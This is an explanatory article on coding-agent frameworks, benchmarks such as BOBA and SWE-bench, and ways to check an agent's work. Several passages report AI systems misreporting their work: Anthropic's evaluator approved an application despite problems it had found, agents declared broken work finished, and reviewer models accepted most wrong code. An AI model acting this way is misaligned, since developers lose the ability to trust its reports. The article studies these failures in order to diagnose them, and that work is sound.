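Kapoor and colleagues compared SWE-agent, which has its own interface for editing code, with a general framework that uses the same tools and prompts for every kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software tasks, SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite the gaps for three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the general framework, GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% respectively, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points.

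These models date from 2025. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the full benchmark with mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a shell (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Some of this progress may come from the tasks appearing in training data, but current models probably depend less on special editing commands.

The better framework can also change with the codebase. Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ISO-Bench*, asked agents to speed up vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. A patch succeeded if it performed at least about as well as an expert's and, in a language model's judgment, changed the right part of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in TRAE, an open-source framework:

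| Codebase | Framework | Found the right target | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM (39 tasks) | Claude Code | 33 | 18 (46.2%) |
| | TRAE | 31 | 11 (28.2%) |
| SGLang (15 tasks) | Claude Code | 12 | 4 (26.7%) |
| | TRAE | 15 | 12 (80.0%) |

The model usually found the right code in either framework. Most of the gap arose afterwards, when it had to turn the diagnosis into a faster program. Claude Code's lead of seven tasks on vLLM could be chance, but TRAE's lead of eight tasks out of 15 on SGLang is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5's results in Codex and TRAE differed by only one task on each codebase, so it showed no comparable reversal.

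Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three frameworks on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The bare framework had no retries, no checks and no way to compress the conversation. The full one had all of these, checked each step and could return to a saved state. Moving from the bare framework to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%. This is good evidence that a framework can correct errors, although it doesn't show which component corrected them.

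Within any one framework, the models differed by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between frameworks was 7.8 times the variance between models. They don't present this ratio as universal, and a high ratio was likely because they had picked three models with similar scores and three frameworks designed to differ.

The widest set of combinations comes from Zhao and colleagues, who report these success rates on their 89 Terminal-Bench tasks:

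| Framework | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Devstral 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Coder | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 34% | 35% | 36% | 27% | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| OpenHands | 45% | 35% | 31% | 35% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Terminus-2 | 39% | 40% | 41% | 43% | 33% | 29% | 40% |

The range from 19% to 45% overstates the effect of the framework because the lowest and highest scores came from different models as well as different frameworks. The frameworks scored 30%, 34% and 38% when averaged over the models, and the models ranged from 30% to 39% when averaged over the frameworks, so the two factors mattered about equally.

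Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so many of the differences within a column could be due to chance. Gemini's rise from 19% to 40% is harder to explain that way. Terminus-2 also scored at least as high as mini-swe-agent with all seven models, though it may have an advantage here because it is Terminal-Bench's own reference framework.

### Evidence for small effects

Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit. Each cell shows the share of all tasks solved, followed by the number solved from a subset of 51 hard ones:

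| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% / 43 | 96.6% / 44 | 96.4% / 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% / 45 | 96.0% / 41 | 97.7% / 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% / 29 | 84.1% / 21 | 91.6% / 32 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairwise differences between frameworks was statistically significant, at 1.7 points. Scores near 100% leave little room for a framework to help, but GLM-5.3 also scored almost the same in every framework on the hard tasks. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two frameworks.

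*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three frameworks, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, using two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each combination attempted 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once, for 300 runs in total. Depending on the framework, Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax 38% to 46%. The largest difference between frameworks was 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so the experiment rules out a gap as large as SWE-agent's but not a moderately large one.

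The framework test in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* uses 58 chains, each a series of 20 requests on one codebase. It compares four models in mini-swe-agent with the same models in three other frameworks, with one attempt each. The table shows how many chains ended with all tests passing and, in brackets, how many of those never failed a request or broke an earlier test on the way:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
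|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 (29) | 31 (27) | 34 (30) | 35 (29) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 (20) | 28 (21) | 32 (21) | 23 (13) |
| Kimi K3 | 30 (19) | 27 (20) | 28 (20) | 22 (16) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 (24) | 15 (11) | 22 (15) | 24 (20) |

No model completed more chains in another framework than in mini-swe-agent. Seven of the 12 differences were compatible with zero, and the other five favored mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in Codex, although OpenAI makes both the model and the framework.

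Subtracting the numbers in brackets gives the number of chains in which the agent made an error and later repaired it. There were 41 with mini-swe-agent, 30 with OpenHands, 26 with Pi and 22 with Codex, and mini-swe-agent had the most for every model. The counts are small and come from single attempts, but they show no sign that the more elaborate frameworks helped agents correct their errors.

### What 0.3% of the variance means

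Dan and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in results each factor explains. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the framework for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and framework for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is unexplained. The framework's small share does not necessarily mean its effect is negligible, because it describes the result of a single attempt, which can only be a pass or a fail.

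If attempts succeed with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). A factor that explains a share f of it produces average scores with a standard deviation of

√(f × p(1 − p))

For a benchmark on which half of all attempts succeed, p(1 − p) is 0.25. The mean score in this experiment was about 94%, which gives 0.057:

| Factor | Share of variance | Spread at a mean score of 50% | Spread at a mean score of 94% |
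|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 0.29% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Model | 2.65% | 8.1 points | 3.9 points |

The experiment's averages agree with the last column. Over the three models, Pi averaged 92.2%, mini-swe-agent 94.3% and OpenCode 95.2%, so the best and worst frameworks differed by 3 points. The models' averages differed by 8.5 points.

Much larger effects also look small on this scale. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the frameworks averaged 53%, 58% and 63%, and these differences account for 0.7% of the variance in single results. Even the 34-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in two frameworks would account for only about 12%. Most of the variance in single results comes from differences between tasks and from chance, which partly average out over a whole benchmark.

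Some of the claims about variance therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the ratio of 7.8 compares average scores while the 0.3% refers to single attempts. The results still conflict on the size of the gap between frameworks, which was 10 points in one experiment and 3 in the other.

The 0.3% also covers only a framework's average effect. If Pi helped on 30 tasks and hurt on 30 others, its average would not change, and the effect would be part of the remaining 65%. Dan and colleagues counted only one attempt per combination, so they can't separate such effects from chance.

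### Why the results disagree

The largest gaps appeared where one framework lacked something the model needed. The general framework had no tools designed for editing a repository, and the bare framework had no retries or checks. The step-by-step agents in the GAIA comparison also had different tools from the agents that planned first.

Mini-swe-agent, Pi, OpenCode, OpenHands and Codex all let the model run commands, read the output and write its own tests. None of them has access to the hidden tests, so if the model's own tests miss an error in one framework, the model will probably miss it in another too. The BOBA results fit this explanation, since in 139 of the 264 comparisons where both frameworks failed a chain, they first failed at the same request.

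Similarly, Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback. They found the same pattern of failure in all four frameworks they examined, but they describe their finding on recovery as only directional.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with mini-swe-agent's 30-second time limit as without it, even though the limit made agents wait for background jobs. Pi has no time limit for single commands, which can also do harm. In the BOBA test, four chains got stuck in one command for more than two hours and counted as failures.

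Some differences between frameworks come from faults that have little to do with the model's ability. Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version of Node from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with that version and the grader then crashed. Kapoor and colleagues describe conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark told agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, while the framework told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark graded as wrong.

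A framework can have a much larger effect if it makes the decisions itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a task in which an agent collects records from an unreliable data service. The original framework retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same in it. Claude scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to make these decisions and a stricter scorer compared the records with the correct ones, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while Qwen and Llama scored zero.

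The original scorer gave invented records the same score as correct ones. But changing the scorer alone left all the models tied, because the framework's code performed the task almost perfectly for each of them. Developers can use code in this way for any step with fixed rules, such as removing duplicates, but it is much less useful for finding an unfamiliar bug.

### What changes instead

Token use varies more than the score, though perhaps less than the largest reported gap would imply. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. OpenCode's total works out at about 26,000 tokens per turn and Goose's at fewer than 800, which is hardly possible for a framework that resends its instructions and history on every turn. Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two frameworks, which Vats and Golev name as one possible cause of the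 gap.

OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands, which reports tokens in the same way. Dan and colleagues found a similar difference for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every framework. A developer who switches between current coding frameworks can therefore more realistically expect token use per solved task to differ by a factor of up to two.

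The way runs fail also depends on the framework. Vats and Golev sorted the failures by a fixed rule, with these results for 100 runs of each framework:

| How the run failed | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Hang or software error | 6 | 7 | 13 |

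They interpret Goose's reasoning failures as cases where the agent stopped because it was stuck, while OpenHands more often accepted a plausible but wrong result. If so, OpenHands users would need to check finished work more carefully. But part of the pattern comes from the settings. OpenCode had no turn limit, so its long runs ended when they ran out of time.

The original causes of failure seem to change less across frameworks. In the 21 combinations that Zhao and colleagues studied, misused information caused an average of 58% of failures in mini-swe-agent, 54% in OpenHands and 62% in Terminus-2. A different framework may therefore stop an agent sooner or let it run longer after the same kind of false assumption.

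### Correcting a particular error

When a developer knows which error an agent keeps making, changing one part of the framework is easier to evaluate than replacing all of it. One candidate is a rule that agents must run tests after their last edit. In the runs of Dan and colleagues, agents that did this had about twice the odds of solving the task, for all three models, with the framework, programming language and length of run held constant. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to test when the work is already going well. A developer could find out whether the rule helps by adding it to the framework and repeating the same tasks.

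An agent may also fail to mention what blocked its work. A developer can target this error by changing the prompt, for example by instructing the agent to list any obstacles, such as a missing file, in its final message.

Such an instruction doesn't supply the missing file, so it may not raise the share of tasks solved. But if the agent follows it, the user can see the problem and correct it. Instructions don't always work. In SafeActBench, a warning about missing evidence had no clear effect. To test an instruction, a developer can plant the same obstacle in a set of tasks, run them with and without the instruction, and count how often the final message mentions the obstacle. The test also needs tasks without an obstacle, because the instruction might lead the agent to report problems that don't exist.

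## Giving a coding agent a series of requests

When a coding agent receives a series of requests, it builds on its own earlier work, including any errors, whichever framework it runs in. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, measures how those errors affect the agent's work on later requests.

One of its cases involves cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change its behavior. Two of them, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`, had to register the function as a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9, in a new conversation, asked for all three decorators to work together on one function. The agent searched the project's history for earlier behavior to preserve and found that the latest commit had added the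 decorators. That commit was its own work on request 8, but the agent concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It rewrote the decorators so that only `@app.command` registered a function. Its tests passed, and it reported that the work was complete. `@app.argument` and `@app.option` no longer worked alone, and they stayed broken for the remaining 11 requests.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests that the developers had added at that point in the project's history. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and never receives the results of the hidden tests. The chain continues even if the agent fails a request. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain.

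The main results look inconsistent at first because they use four definitions of success:

| Success rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| 95% on average | A single request, starting from the developers' own correct code |
| 66–84%, depending on the model | A request within a chain, if its tests and those of all earlier requests pass |
| 51% on average | A whole chain, if every test passes after request 20 |
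| 39% on average | A whole chain in which the agent never missed a request or broke a test |

The second figure is lower than the first mainly because an old error counts against every later request until the agent repairs it. Of the 55,545 requests graded in the first attempts, 73% passed every test and 9% introduced a new failure. The other 18% introduced no new failure, but a test from an earlier request was still failing.

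The last figure is what a constant failure rate would produce. While a chain was still free of errors, Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, failed about 3% of requests, and Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest, about 6%. Over 20 requests, this gives

0.97²⁰ = 54% and 0.94²⁰ = 29%

The measured rates were 55.8% and 27.5%. Failures were slightly less common in the first five requests than in the last five, but a constant rate fits every model to within three percentage points.

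The drop from 95% to 51% therefore doesn't show that errors spread. With a 5% failure rate per request, only 36% of chains would be free of errors after 20 requests, even if no error affected later requests. The actual result after request 20 is better because agents repaired everything in 360 of the 1,697 chains that broke. Evidence that errors spread has to come from experiments that change the code a request builds on.

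The models also tended to fail the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed another 44. Independent failures would have produced fewer than one chain of each kind. When two models failed the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Handing the work to a different model is therefore less of a safeguard than it would be if the models failed independently.

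Some of the shared failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Language models wrote and audited the requests, and people have not yet reviewed them. When a judge model reran 1,733 doubtful failures, it found 795 in which a hidden test was stricter than the written request or contradicted it. Those 795 make up 17% of all new failures, although agents passed nearly all of the 1,733 requests in other attempts.

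The projects are all in Python, and half had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. The ten models don't include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may fail less often. Even if a model failed on only 1% of requests, about 18% of 20-request chains would contain an error.

### Code the agent wrote itself

Agents might do worse when requests come in a series just because their own code is harder to build on than a person's. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave eleven models the same request on two versions of a project. In one version, developers had written the code for the earlier requests. In the other, the agent had written it, retrying each request until the hidden tests passed.

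On average, success rates were only 1 percentage point lower on the agents' own code than on the developers' code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The comparison covers only stages that an agent could reach with correct code, so it provides little evidence about projects where the agent failed earlier.

Code can pass its tests and still become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at each stage. In one problem, it builds a code search tool that handles only Python files at first, then JavaScript and C++ too, and later searches by the structure of the code. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the next stage. The instructions describe only what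 the program must do, so the agent makes all the design decisions.

One of their two measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f has a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10 divided by the mass of all functions. For example, a 100-line function with a CC of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with a CC of 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

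The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion rose over the stages of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding branches to it.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 projects on GitHub. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code as in the GitHub projects. The growth comparison is weaker because one stage adds a feature to a small new program, while the interval between two sampled commits can cover any amount of work on an old one.

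No agent passed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all tests at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% when tests from earlier stages are excluded. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a later leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%, so newer models have made little progress on this measure.

It is less clear whether the declining quality causes the failures. When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across three models, the prompt lowered the pass rate by an average of 2.4 points, and two of the models' code still got worse from stage to stage. Cleaner code did not help agents pass later stages, at least in problems of three to eight stages. It may matter more in longer projects, or when a person has to maintain the program.

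The two benchmarks also leave different decisions to the agent. BOBA's requests name the modules and functions that the tests will call, and the agent usually extends an existing project. A developer who asks an agent to design a program from scratch can't assume it will be as easy to build on as a person's code, even if it passes every test.

### The cost of one unnoticed error

The results are very different when a request builds on incorrect code. Cuadron and Gupta took cases where an agent had submitted work as complete but failed the hidden tests, and issued the next request as if the code had passed. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the earlier error wasn't counted twice.

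The requests that follow a missed one may simply be harder. For three of the five models, the researchers therefore also had the agent attempt the same next requests on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failure rate after a verified request | Failure rate after an unnoticed error | Same requests as in the previous column, on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
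| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5's failure rate was 18 points higher after an unnoticed error, but about half of that increase came from harder requests. The 95% interval for the remaining 9 points runs from −2 to 20, so the true effect could be zero. For GPT-6 Astra, 15 points remained after accounting for harder requests. For Kimi K3, the value in the last column is lower than the value in the first, so harder requests explain none of the increase. Depending on the model, a single unnoticed error raised the failure rate of the next request by an estimated 9 to 19 points.

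Even when the next request did not touch the code involved in the missed request, the failure rate was 14 to 26 percentage points higher than on correct code, though these estimates are imprecise.

Starting a new conversation did not remove the problem. For the three models tested, restarting on the same faulty code without any message changed the next request's failure rate by between −1 and +4 points. The faulty files were enough to pass on the error without the earlier conversation.

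Failure rates were higher still when several errors had accumulated. Claude Fable 5 failed 13% of later requests when one earlier error remained unrepaired, 36% with two and 66% with four. Chains with four errors are also the hardest, so the errors themselves cause only part of this increase.

### Why agents overlook these errors

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure broke something that had worked before, and most of the tests that broke came from an earlier request in the same chain. As in the cleo case, the new feature often worked. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behavior broke, so anyone who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

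Agents ran tests before submitting on 97% of requests, but a passing run barely predicted whether the submission would pass the hidden tests. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. This is partly because the agent's tests reflect its own understanding of the request. The project also contained no hidden tests from earlier requests, so the agent could run every test it had without checking whether its code met the requirements of those requests.

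Outdated tests can even mislead an agent. In a chain based on lkml, a library for reading and writing a data-modeling language, Claude Fable 5 found two failing tests unrelated to its current request and changed the code to make them pass. Two earlier requests had deliberately changed the behavior those tests checked, so the agent undid its own correct work.

Sometimes the agent's own test output showed the failure before grading. In 43 of 300 sampled misses, that output included a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the test was still failing the last time it appeared.

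Starting each request in a new conversation probably makes some of these errors more likely, because an agent that remembers earlier requests has a better chance of preserving the work done for them. In earlier runs on the same chains, four of the models worked through each chain in a single conversation. Claude Fable 5 passed every request in 65.7% of those chains, compared with 36.4% in its first attempts with a new conversation for each request. The other three models also did better in a single conversation, by 11 to 16 points. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, which may account for part of the gap.

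Once something breaks, it usually stays broken. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

### Model review of finished code

A second model might find errors that an agent can't find in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations without knowing which model had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was matched with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write tests.

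Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reviewers failed in opposite ways:

- The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient. They accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations.
- The GPT models were strict. They rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of the pairs.

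In ordinary use, most finished work is correct, so false rejections become more common. Suppose 86 of 1,000 submissions are faulty, which is the rate at which requests introduced new failures in the chains. At the measured rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch 20 of the faulty submissions and reject 71 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would catch 51 faulty submissions and reject 534 correct ones. A developer would have to investigate every rejection and would still miss many errors.

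The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. A developer who uses a model reviewer should therefore at least choose a different model from the one that wrote the code.

### An evaluator that uses the application

Other developers have had better results with a separate model as a check. In March 2026, Anthropic described a framework for building whole applications over several hours. It has three agents:

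1. A planner turns a short request into a product specification.
2. A generator writes the application, one feature at a time.
3. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and also tests its interfaces and database.

Before coding starts on a feature, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what a finished version must do. For a level editor in a game-making program, this agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator then scores the work, and if any score is below a fixed threshold, the generator receives a detailed report and has to try again.

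Claude Opus 4.5 built the game-making program twice, once with this framework and once as a single agent. In the single agent's version, the game didn't work because its characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. In the framework's version, the game was playable but still had faults. The full framework cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

This is only one pair of runs, and the framework also added a planner and far more computing time, so the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement. But its reports do show that it caught errors, such as a record button in the generator's unfinished music program that switched on and off without capturing any sound.

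At first, Anthropic's evaluator found real problems but then justified approving the application anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The developer repeatedly compared the evaluator's verdicts with his own and revised its instructions. Even then, it missed errors in deeply nested features.

Running the code can't fully explain why Anthropic's evaluator did better than BOBA's reviewers, since they could run code too. It may also have helped that the evaluator had a list of specific behaviors to try, which it had helped write before it saw the code, and that its instructions had been adjusted to match a person's judgment. The errors were probably easier to find, too. A record button that records nothing is obvious to anyone who uses it, while BOBA's wrong implementations had already passed the author's own checks and often broke something outside the request. Anthropic doesn't report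 what share of errors the evaluator missed, so the evaluator may be less reliable than the examples suggest.

An agent can also miss faults when it looks at the result. In *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer describes an agent that redesigned a website, took a screenshot, examined it and declared the work finished. The main image was a solid black rectangle, and the cards on the page could not be clicked. Clicking a card would have exposed the problem with the cards. The black rectangle was visible in the screenshot, but the agent accepted it anyway, so an evaluator also needs a clear description of what the page should look like.

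Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 needed the evaluator less than its predecessor did, and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. An evaluator is worth its cost mainly on tasks that the model can't yet do reliably alone.

### One verdict from outside

A person who uses the program can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much this knowledge helps an agent. After missing a request, the agent received a message without details saying that external verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work.

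In a continuing conversation, the agents repaired between 29% and 45% of their misses. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as after a request that had been right from the start. After an unsuccessful one, it failed 23% to 31% of the time. (Successful repairs may be more common in easier projects, so not all of this difference comes from the repair.)

In BOBA's standard setting, where each repair takes place in a new conversation, the message raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained from 1 to 22 points, and seven of the ten gains were statistically significant.

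Naming the failing tests once repaired many more misses than sending the bare message once. In the same conversation, it achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message, and further rounds repaired more. In a new conversation, even four rounds of the bare message repaired fewer misses than naming the tests once:

| Model and setting | Bare message, one round | Failing tests named, one round | Bare message, repeated |
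|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after 8 rounds |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after 8 rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after 4 rounds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after 4 rounds |

The percentages are shares of misses repaired. The bare message seems to lead to fewer repairs in a new conversation, probably because the agent no longer knows how it did the work or what it was unsure about. Adding the name of a failing test makes up for some of that loss.

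Repairs also broke some working tests. With the bare message, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points, although only four of the ten increases were statistically significant. Naming the tests led to larger changes and more breakage. For Claude Opus 5.5, 12.0% of repair rounds broke a working test when the message named the tests, compared with 7.2% after the bare message.

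The verdicts in these experiments came from the hidden tests, so they never missed a failure that the tests could detect. A person who tries out a feature will miss some, and will sometimes report a fault that doesn't exist. To measure the cost of false alarms, the researchers rejected correct work at random in 100 chains:

| Model, in a continuing conversation | No verdicts | Perfect verdicts | 10% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
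|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

A chain counts as completed if every request in it passed. Occasional false alarms did little harm because the agent usually made a harmless change and resubmitted. Only 1% to 2% of false alarms led it to break correct work. When each repair began in a new conversation, that share rose to between 3.5% and 11.4% in the completed tests. In this setup, with a false-alarm rate of 50%, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 76% with perfect verdicts and 69% with no verdicts.

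A strict model reviewer rejects correct work about that often and also misses 40% to 55% of the errors, so using one to send the verdicts could cancel most of the benefit.

### How to delegate a series of requests

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, divides the controls around a coding agent into guides, which steer it before it acts, and sensors, which check the result and let it correct itself. An agent with only guides never finds out whether they worked, and one with only sensors keeps making the same mistakes. For a series of requests, a developer can combine the two as follows:

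1. **Decide how to check the request before sending it.** Write down a few specific behaviors with their expected results, including one unusual case. Take the expected results from what the user needs, not from the agent's code.

2. **Tell the agent what earlier requests require.** Keep a short list of accepted requirements in the project, along with their tests, and update both when a request deliberately changes old behavior. When BOBA's researchers left the tests of accepted requests in the project, the two models with comparable runs succeeded 4 to 5 points more often on the next request. Some of that gain came from names in the tests that hinted at what later requests expected. In the cleo case, such tests would have failed as soon as the agent changed the decorators.

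3. **Check the old behavior as well as the new.** Run all accepted tests after each request, then use the new feature in the running program. Compilers and tests are cheap enough to run after every change, so a person's time is better spent on what they can't cover.

4. **Do this before the next request.** If checking every request is impractical, keep the unchecked batches short. At a 5% failure rate, the chance that a batch contains at least one error is 23% after five requests and 40% after ten. Always check a request that later ones will depend on, such as a change to how the program stores its data.

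5. **Report what happened.** "The command is missing when I use `@app.option` alone" gives the agent far more to work with than "this is wrong". Send the report in the conversation in which the agent did the work, if it is still open. In a new one, include the original request. After the repair, run all the tests again, because the repair may have broken something else.

6. **Stop after three or four failed repairs.** When the researchers kept repeating the bare message, no round after the fourth repaired more than about 2% of the original errors. Successful repairs took a median of 17 to 19 model calls, while the agents spent more than 70 on errors they never repaired. At that point, find the cause yourself or rewrite the request. It may also help to restore the last version that passed every check and explain what went wrong, although BOBA didn't test this.

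7. **Reduce the checking slowly.** Record how many requests fail their first check. Twenty in a row without an error may seem convincing, but an agent with a failure rate of almost 14% would still manage that about one time in twenty. It takes about 60 to rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, and a new model or a different kind of task starts the count again.
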